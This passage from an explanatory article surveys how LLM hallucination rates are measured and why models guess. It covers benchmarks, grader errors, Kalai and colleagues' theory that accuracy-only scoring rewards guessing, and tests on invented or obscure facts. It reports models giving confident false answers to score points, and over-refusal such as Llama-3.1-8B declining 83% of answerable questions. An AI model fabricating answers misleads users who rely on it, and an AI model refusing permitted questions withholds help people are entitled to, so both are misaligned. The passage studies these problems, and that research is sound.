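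A summary needs a different check, because the evidence is in the prompt. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long. The prompt tells the model to use only the article and not its own knowledge. Vectara's detection model then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

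Vectara's rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles summarised

The rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also reports the share of articles that each model summarised. A correct fact that isn't in the article can count against a model, as it would under Ji and colleagues' definition of extrinsic hallucination. In the first results on the current set of articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several larger models that use thinking, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%. Longer and more complex articles led to higher rates.

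Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (2025) combines four tests. The grounding test checks answers against a supplied document, and the other three cover closed-book questions, questions with search, and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, at 68.8%. Accuracy also falls when a model declines to answer, so the remaining 31.2% is not a rate of false answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's model came first on a test that Google designed, but also credits Google with keeping some of the questions private and using outside sources such as Wikipedia.

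These designs also differ in whether they count claims or whole answers. *HalluLens* (2025) describes HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions for which responses are scored both by the share of their statements that are false and by the share of responses with at least one false statement. The second figure can be far higher. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with ten claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so a company could truthfully report either 2% or 18% for the same summaries.

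### Errors by graders and in reference answers

A grader can mislabel a reply, and its instructions may not settle every case. The original AA-Omniscience grading prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, yet one of its examples counts a height of 1.75 metres as correct when the reference is 1.73. It accepts "100.2 million" for a reference of "100 million", but counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct for a reference of 28. A partially correct answer adds nothing to accuracy, so the grader's choice in such cases affects the score.

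Jackson and colleagues originally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna and reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks, moved by less than a point. The company changed the graders of two other tests at the same time, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience.

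Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students, who checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judge agreed with their joint decision 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed with it 81.8% of the time. The sample was small and came from only one of the four subjects.

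False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. If h is the true share of summaries with a hallucination, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 3% of a model's summaries were bad, the detector would report a rate of 7.3%, and most of the summaries it flagged would be fine. If 30% of another model's summaries were bad, it would report 27.5%. The detector would therefore overstate the better model's rate and understate the worse model's, even though its error rates are the same for both.

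Researchers connected with Vectara have studied this problem. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human labels for summaries from the company's leaderboard, which researchers can use to test detectors against human judgment. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judging model examples of hallucinations that people found in other summaries of the same article. FaithJudge agreed with people notably more often than existing automatic methods did, so some of the labels from those methods must have been wrong by human standards.

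The reference answer can be wrong too. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors. This hardly affects the comparison between o4-mini's error rate of 75% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26%, but it matters much more for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. That system reached 95.1% accuracy, so faulty questions could account for more than half of its errors.

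Errors in the reference answers affect conditional rates especially strongly when accuracy is high. If, hypothetically, 3% of the v1.1 reference answers were wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 had answered all of those questions correctly, its true error rate would be 9% rather than 12%, and its conditional rate would be 50% rather than 57%.

### Question selection, prompts and search

Researchers often choose questions because models get them wrong. This keeps a benchmark useful as models improve, but it also raises the error rate. If a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, its error rate is 10%. A new set of those 1,000 questions and 1,000 that it got right would give the same model an error rate of 50%.

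Several benchmarks select for difficulty. HaluEval 2.0 includes only the questions on which models were most likely to hallucinate. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on artificial worlds, has a hard subset of 12 tasks on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average on this subset, 15.5%. Such figures can help researchers compare models on difficult cases, but they don't estimate how often someone asking ordinary questions will get a false answer. The same is true of AA-Omniscience, whose questions were also filtered for difficulty.

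Selection can also favour some models over others. The researchers keep questions that are hard for the models they tried, but these may be easy for a new model with different knowledge gaps. Jackson and colleagues raise a related concern that, because they used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions, the wording may suit models from the same family.

The prompt affects how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong, and Vectara provides a sentence for models to use if they can't summarise an article. HalluHard requires detailed claims with citations, which gives a model many more chances to make a mistake. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often in a separate test with short questions than in HalluHard's long conversations. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so the comparison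 doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

Another concern is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training text. If a model has memorised the answers, its score will overstate what it knows. AA-Omniscience therefore published only a small share of its questions and kept the rest private. When v1.1 launched, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because models would have had little time to train on newly published questions. If later models do noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be a warning sign of contamination.

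When a model can use search, SimpleQA mainly tests whether it can find and read a page rather than whether it remembers the fact. On this benchmark, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, while the larger GPT-5 with thinking and search reached 95.1%. The models also differ in size, but the questions are easy to look up.

On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the share of claims with faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6%, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Search didn't help in every subject. With search, the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2 with thinking did slightly worse on law.

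### Why these rates don't form one ranking

Gemini 3 Pro's results on these tests, all from late 2025 or early 2026, range from 13.6% to 88%. The Decoder reports the 88% figure, which comes from the original version of AA-Omniscience.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 13.6% | Summaries flagged as hallucinated, among articles summarised |
| HalluHard, without search | 61.9% | Faulty claims among those checked, averaged with faulty programming replies |
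| AA-Omniscience, original version | 88% | Wrong answers among all answers that were not correct |
| FACTS | 68.8% | Overall accuracy score, where higher is better |

The results in the table are consistent with each other, because a model may stay close to an article when it has one and still guess at nearly every obscure fact it can't recall. A Vectara rate can't be converted into an AA-Omniscience rate, since the two measure different behaviour on different material.

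Even the ranking of models can change between benchmarks. CodingFleet, whose platform offers the models it compares, lists Vectara rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, where lower is better. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second on the AA-Omniscience net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of GPT-5.5.

The effect of thinking seems to depend on the task too. On HalluHard, switching it on lowered GPT-5's rate from 71.8% to 64.8%, but the DeepSeek versions with and without thinking had almost the same rate. More thinking didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. On Vectara's test, several well-known thinking models did worse than simpler ones. However, Vectara compared different models rather than the same model with thinking on and off, so its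 results don't show that thinking caused the extra errors.

### Why a rate doesn't reveal a cause

Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted it didn't know. The grader compares only the reply and the reference answer, so a model that never learned the facts can get the same rate as one that failed to recall them, as with the older measures for summaries. The rate therefore can't show whether a model needs more training text or a better way to recall what it has already learned.

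Comparing the same model with and without search gives slightly more information, because it changes one possible cause of false answers. Faulty references on HalluHard fell sharply with search, which suggests that many occurred because the model couldn't produce the right details from memory. But search would help just as much whether the model had never learned those details or had learned them and failed to recall them.

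Models get the content of a paper wrong more often than its title. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that this is because titles appear on many web pages, while the detailed findings often appear only in the paper itself, so a model has fewer chances to learn them. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't measure how often each title or finding appeared in the training text, or test whether the models could recall the same findings when asked in another way.

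## Why a trained model guesses: the statistical theory

Kalai and colleagues propose a two-part explanation for why a model gives a wrong answer when it could say "I don't know". They posted it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The first part is a mathematical proof about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It shows that a model that predicts text well will generate some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The second part is an argument about the tests developers use afterwards, most of which reward guessing.

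### From generating text to judging it

The proof turns a language model into a classifier. A model assigns a probability to any text, so we can set a cut-off and classify every text above it as valid and every text below it as an error. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. An honest "I don't know" counts as valid. They write p(x) for the probability of text x in the pretraining distribution and p̂(x) for the probability that the model gives it. They assume that the training text is free of errors, so p(E) = 0. The judge then takes a test in which half the items are texts drawn from p and half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. It calls x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.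 The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability of those texts under p.

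The factor of 2 arises with both kinds of mistake the judge can make. The first is accepting an error. Each accepted error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. The second is rejecting a valid text. If, for example, the rejected texts make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the test, because only half the test comes from real text. If δ is near zero, the model must also put about 20% of its probability on rejected texts. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 20% must go to errors.

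The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model, which never abstains, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Of these, 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about the true date, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

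A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does a model that only recites its training text. The bound allows this because δ is large for both. The first model puts all its probability on a reply that real text may seldom contain, and the second gives no probability to true statements it hasn't seen. Both predict text poorly, and pretraining pushes models away from such behaviour.

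Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would lower that average. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the absolute slope of the average with respect to this factor, so δ is zero when the average is at a minimum. OpenAI's preprint also reproduces a GPT-4 chart in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. This evidence is indirect because δ concerns whole generated texts, not a choice among four answer letters.

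### Facts that appear once

The judge makes the most mistakes where the training text has no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues model this case with "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, roughly as birthdays are. A model can memorise the answers in its training text, but it cannot infer the other answers from that text.

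In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues base the proof on the fact that the trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. The judge then does no better than a coin toss on unseen questions. If unseen birthdays account for 20% of the birthday statements in real text, the judge gets half of that 20% wrong, which is 10% of the test, and doubling this gives an error rate of 20%.

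We can't directly count the facts missing from a training set, but we can estimate their share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn isn't in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose a training set has ten birthday statements, of which five are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two local councillors. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. This works because a statement removed at random can stand in for the next one. The person it describes will be missing from the other nine only if that person is one of the councillors, which happens 20% of the time. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate.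 With a million, the supplement's formula puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

Together, these steps give the result for facts seen once. If N is the number of training examples and sr (the singleton rate) is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N, then with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

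Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the corrections lower this minimum by roughly one percentage point, to 19% minus δ. With a million, they lower it by 12 points, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20% in the billion-example case, so the guaranteed minimum can't be much higher.

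The learner that Kalai and colleagues construct memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw only once, and all its errors are on people who never appeared. They are therefore not claiming that models get once-seen facts wrong, and use those facts only to estimate how many people never appeared. The 20% is a share of questions weighted by how often they come up, so a celebrity's birthday counts for more than a councillor's.

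*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) contains an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstentions. It concerns statements such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of these statements appeared only once in training, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it generated. The proof assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and, in its simplest form, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala point out that if many people ate predictable lunches, a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. They also assume that training documents are independent, and acknowledge that real ones are not.

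The 20% figure is hypothetical and doesn't come from any real training set. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Why abstaining loses points

Developers train a model further between pretraining and release, partly to reduce false answers, so the first half of the theory can't explain why a finished chatbot still gives them. Kalai and colleagues attribute these remaining false answers to the way models are scored.

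Most benchmarks measure accuracy, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6, while "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4.

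This proves what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't measure how far developers shape their models to fit these scores, and OpenAI has released models that abstain often even though this lowers their accuracy. The evidence is stronger that instructions about scoring change behaviour. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, it abstained on 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, and its error rate more than tripled to 76.7%.

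The usual remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which several exams in India and the United States use or have used. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess that is right with probability q earns on average

q − (1 − q)L

This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so guessing pays only if q is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
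|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 or 3 and abstain when it is 9. The same threshold applies if errors cost nothing and an abstention earns t points, because the two rules differ only in scale. (OpenAI's preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers aren't new, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question's prompt, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is high and a bold model does best when it is low, so neither is best overall. If the penalty is stated, one model can adapt to each penalty, and testers can check whether it does. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt these rules, because an extra hallucination test would have little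 effect while many other tests reward guessing.

### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The notes that accompany their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it isn't certain which version they ran. They compared each model's ordinary answers with the answers it gave under a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first, and if not, it returned "I don't know".

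In the table below, each cell gives the average score without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, question alone | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
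| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the question alone, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it prevented many more wrong answers than right ones. The score at L = 1 is the net score, so GPT-5's error rate must have fallen from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every score. But the accuracy columns aren't directly comparable. Abstaining is pointless when only right answers count, so for that rule Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. This version never loses a right answer by abstaining.

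At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues report that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. Errors in the benchmark may account for some of the shortfall at L = 9. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, as one estimate suggests, a model that answered those questions truthfully would lose 0.3 from its average score.

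The experiment shows that a stated rule can change which version of a model scores best. Nobody trained a model on such rules in this study, so it doesn't show that doing so would reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be. A model that behaves well when a prompt states a 75% threshold still needs a default threshold when somebody just asks for a birthday.

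### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not conclude from their paper's title that hallucination is unavoidable. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated in this sense by teaching it to abstain. The 20% minimum therefore doesn't carry over to a finished chatbot such as the one that invented three birthdays for Kalai.

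A model is "calibrated" in the narrow sense used here if it generates texts roughly as often as they occur in real text. A chatbot that says "I don't know" much more often than people write it is miscalibrated in this sense, even if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim. They define a world by a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently. They then adapt a method that Georg Cantor used to compare the sizes of infinite sets. They make a numbered list of all the models at every stage of training, and another of all the questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something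 other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. In a second version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that number, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but it starts with a set of models and then constructs a world in which they fail. It therefore doesn't show that any particular model fails on birthdays or court cases in our world, and it gives no rate of failure. Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that current models fail, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 20 that is over a million strings, and the number doubles with each extra character. Models fail this task because it takes too much computation, so the example is little help in understanding errors caused by missing facts. Xu and colleagues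 acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach, and that it doesn't apply to models that get information about the correct answers from outside sources such as databases.

In September 2025, OpenAI replied to the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Its preprint, which cites Xu and colleagues among those who consider hallucination inevitable, gives the counterexample of a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. The program would never hallucinate if it answered only those questions and well-formed sums, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

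The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues prove that no computable model can answer every question correctly in every possible world, and OpenAI's example shows that a model doesn't have to answer every question. Read strictly, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it differs from the correct answer. But in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will be wrong in some possible world.

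Neither result shows whether a broadly useful assistant can avoid confident false answers. The database program is reliable because it can do very little. OpenAI's preprint cites more relevant theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either generate some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

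Abstention also helps only if a model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model with 0.6 confidence in every answer. It would answer everything at L = 1 and nothing at L = 3, so no penalty would make it withhold only its wrong answers. OpenAI touches on this difficulty with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

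### Which false answers the theory covers

The theory deals most directly with knowledge gaps, one of the three conditions often blamed for confident false answers. It covers only missing facts that nobody could infer from others, and it assumes that a model remembers everything it has seen. A real model may store a rare fact but fail to recall it, which would add errors above the theoretical minimum.

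The proof doesn't cover ambiguous prompts. OpenAI's preprint describes a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can tell from the prompt and the reply alone that the answer is wrong, so the example doesn't fit the proof's division of texts into valid ones and errors. The argument about scoring does apply to some extent, because on most benchmarks a request for clarification earns no more than "I don't know", while a model that picks one meaning and answers has some chance of a point.

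The statistical theory fits reconstruction from partial memory least well. In its model of arbitrary facts, an answer has either appeared in training or it hasn't, so it can't be partly remembered. Invented references are especially hard to explain, because authors publicise their work and most titles should appear several times, on personal web pages, in journals and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because the same parameters must also store everything else the model has learned.

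Kalai and colleagues class such errors under a second category, poor models, in which the model can't represent the facts well or has fitted them badly. Their clearest example is an old kind of program that predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the program uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Kalai and colleagues could work out this minimum error rate for any version of the program. They give no such figure for a modern language model's memory of references, so the theory allows for these errors but doesn't predict how often they occur.

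## Experiments on facts the model lacks

The statistical theory predicts many errors on facts that appear rarely or never in the training text. To test this, researchers need questions where they know, or can estimate, whether a model had a chance to learn the answer.

### Counting how often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched 2.1 terabytes of text for documents relevant to the questions in two large test sets. They counted a document as relevant to a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, for example, if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. On one of the sets, TriviaQA, the open model BLOOM-176B got 25% of questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in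 relevant documents.

The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 relevant documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that had many relevant documents the first time, but changed little on those that had few, where the first model already did badly. This suggests that the model's knowledge comes from those documents, although the second model also had about 30% less training text and was slightly worse overall.

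In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used a measure of frequency that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article about a question's subject. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. A version of GPT-3 got 35% right overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters got 15% of the same 4,000 right, so being larger helped mainly with popular subjects. Popularity made little difference when the question asked which country something was in, probably because the name often suggests the country. A right answer about an obscure subject therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact.

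Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were better at rare facts, but estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience suggests that this estimate was too pessimistic, though nobody can tell from its score how often the tested facts appeared in its training text.

More recent work has repeated the frequency finding and complicated it. *HalluLens* used a language model to write 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, with ten levels of difficulty based on how central each page is to the encyclopedia. All 13 models gave fewer right answers about obscure pages. Many also abstained more often on them, and for Llama-3.1-405B the share of attempted answers that were false stayed roughly level. *HalluLens* thus separates abstentions from false answers, which Kandpal and Mallen scored alike because they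 counted only right answers. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted short word sequences instead of named people and places. Prompts with more common wording led to fewer hallucinations on average, at least on questions where the answer wasn't a phrase to copy from a supplied passage.

Frequency can also mislead a model that has the right fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) argues mathematically that a model may follow a "shortcut", an association common in its training text, instead of the one the question requires. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) says such errors are possible even when the relevant knowledge is accessible. A wrong answer about a rare fact is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, and later tests attribute many of these errors to failed recall.

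### Asking about things that don't exist

Researchers can ensure that a model doesn't know the answer to a question by asking about something they invented. For *HalluLens*, they made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from real names. They then checked that the new names weren't in the databases the real ones came from. They also had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and searched the web to confirm that none existed. Each prompt asked for a description, and a reply counted as a false acceptance if it treated the invented thing as real.

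The table below gives each model's average false acceptance rate and how often the model refused to answer the ordinary Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Treated an invented thing as real | Refused an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 64% |
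| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B fabricated little, but it also refused 83% of the questions it was supposed to answer. General caution doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B refused the same share of answerable questions, yet Claude 3 Sonnet accepted about five times as many invented things.

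GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted 11% and 2%. The models probably accepted mixed names more often because these contain parts of real names, so they look like another species or medicine of a familiar kind. But the two groups of names also cover different subjects, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

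### Events after training, obscure truths and private lives

The models in *HalluLens* date from 2024. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, ran a broader test in August 2026, and fixed their scoring rules before they collected any answers. Their 3,000 questions fall into four categories of 750:

- invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works
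- real events that happened after the model's training data ends
- true but very obscure facts
- values that the researchers had removed from a supplied document, which test the use of a prompt more than knowledge

They switched off search and discarded replies produced with thinking, which left fourteen models. A program sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and unhedged answers that were right or wrong. The table combines abstentions with hedged answers because the program was poor at recognising hedges. The figures cover all four categories and may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

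| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unhedged and false | Unhedged and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Nova Pro | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 49% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 13% |
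| Nova Micro | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 7% |

The program labelled an average of 40% of the replies as unhedged falsehoods, which is probably too high. Two people labelled a sample of 560 replies without seeing the program's labels, and the researchers resolved their disagreements. Compared with these human labels, the program overstated the rate of false answers by about 15 percentage points, which would put the true average nearer 25%. The program also undercounted abstentions and hedges, but less for the Claude models than for the others, so the gap between the Claude models and the others is probably narrower than it appears in the table. The four Claude models still had the four highest overall scores with the human labels.

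For the invented names, we can work out limits on the false answers from the study's overall score. No unhedged answer about an invented thing can be right, so the score for this category reduces to

score = 0.75r + 0.25k

Here r is the share of replies that abstained or hedged, and k, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when the model reported less confidence in its false answers. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.932. Even if k was 1, r must have been at least 0.91, so the model fabricated an answer at most 9% of the time. The lowest-scoring model got 0.106, so its r was at most 0.14 and it fabricated an answer at least 86% of the time. These limits depend on the program's labels, but the range is close to the one in *HalluLens*.

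For events after the training data ends, 4.8% of replies were correct and unhedged, though some of these may have been lucky guesses about predictable events. For obscure facts, the figure was 23.6%, so the models knew some of the facts that Şenol and colleagues had expected them to lack. The researchers note that obscurity makes ignorance likely but doesn't guarantee it. On the document questions that the researchers checked most closely, models abstained or hedged almost every time, so most of the false answers must have come from the other three categories. If the models responded similarly to the rest of the document questions, the program counted about half the replies in those three categories as unhedged falsehoods.

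The study has no answerable questions for comparison with those about invented names, later events and obscure facts. A model that refused too much would therefore look good on all three, as Llama-3.1-8B did on the invented names in *HalluLens*. The study also did not allow thinking, although people now use many of the strongest models with thinking turned on.

Private facts are harder to test at scale, because only the person concerned can check the answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every claim against his own life. Of the 33 models in his results, 20 (61%) made at least one false claim. Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten, including that he had won an ERC research grant. His career isn't really private, since he is a computer scientist with publications and a public post, so some models will have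 learned part of it. The number of errors also depends on how much a model writes. GPT-5-nano gave the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b's reply was about eight times as long. The test shows that a model can avoid fabricating a biography, but one person and one prompt are too few to give a reliable rate of fabrication for people in general.

### Training a model on facts it doesn't know

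Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. As the surveys suggested, fine-tuning on examples that contain facts the model never learned might teach it to answer even when it lacks the facts.

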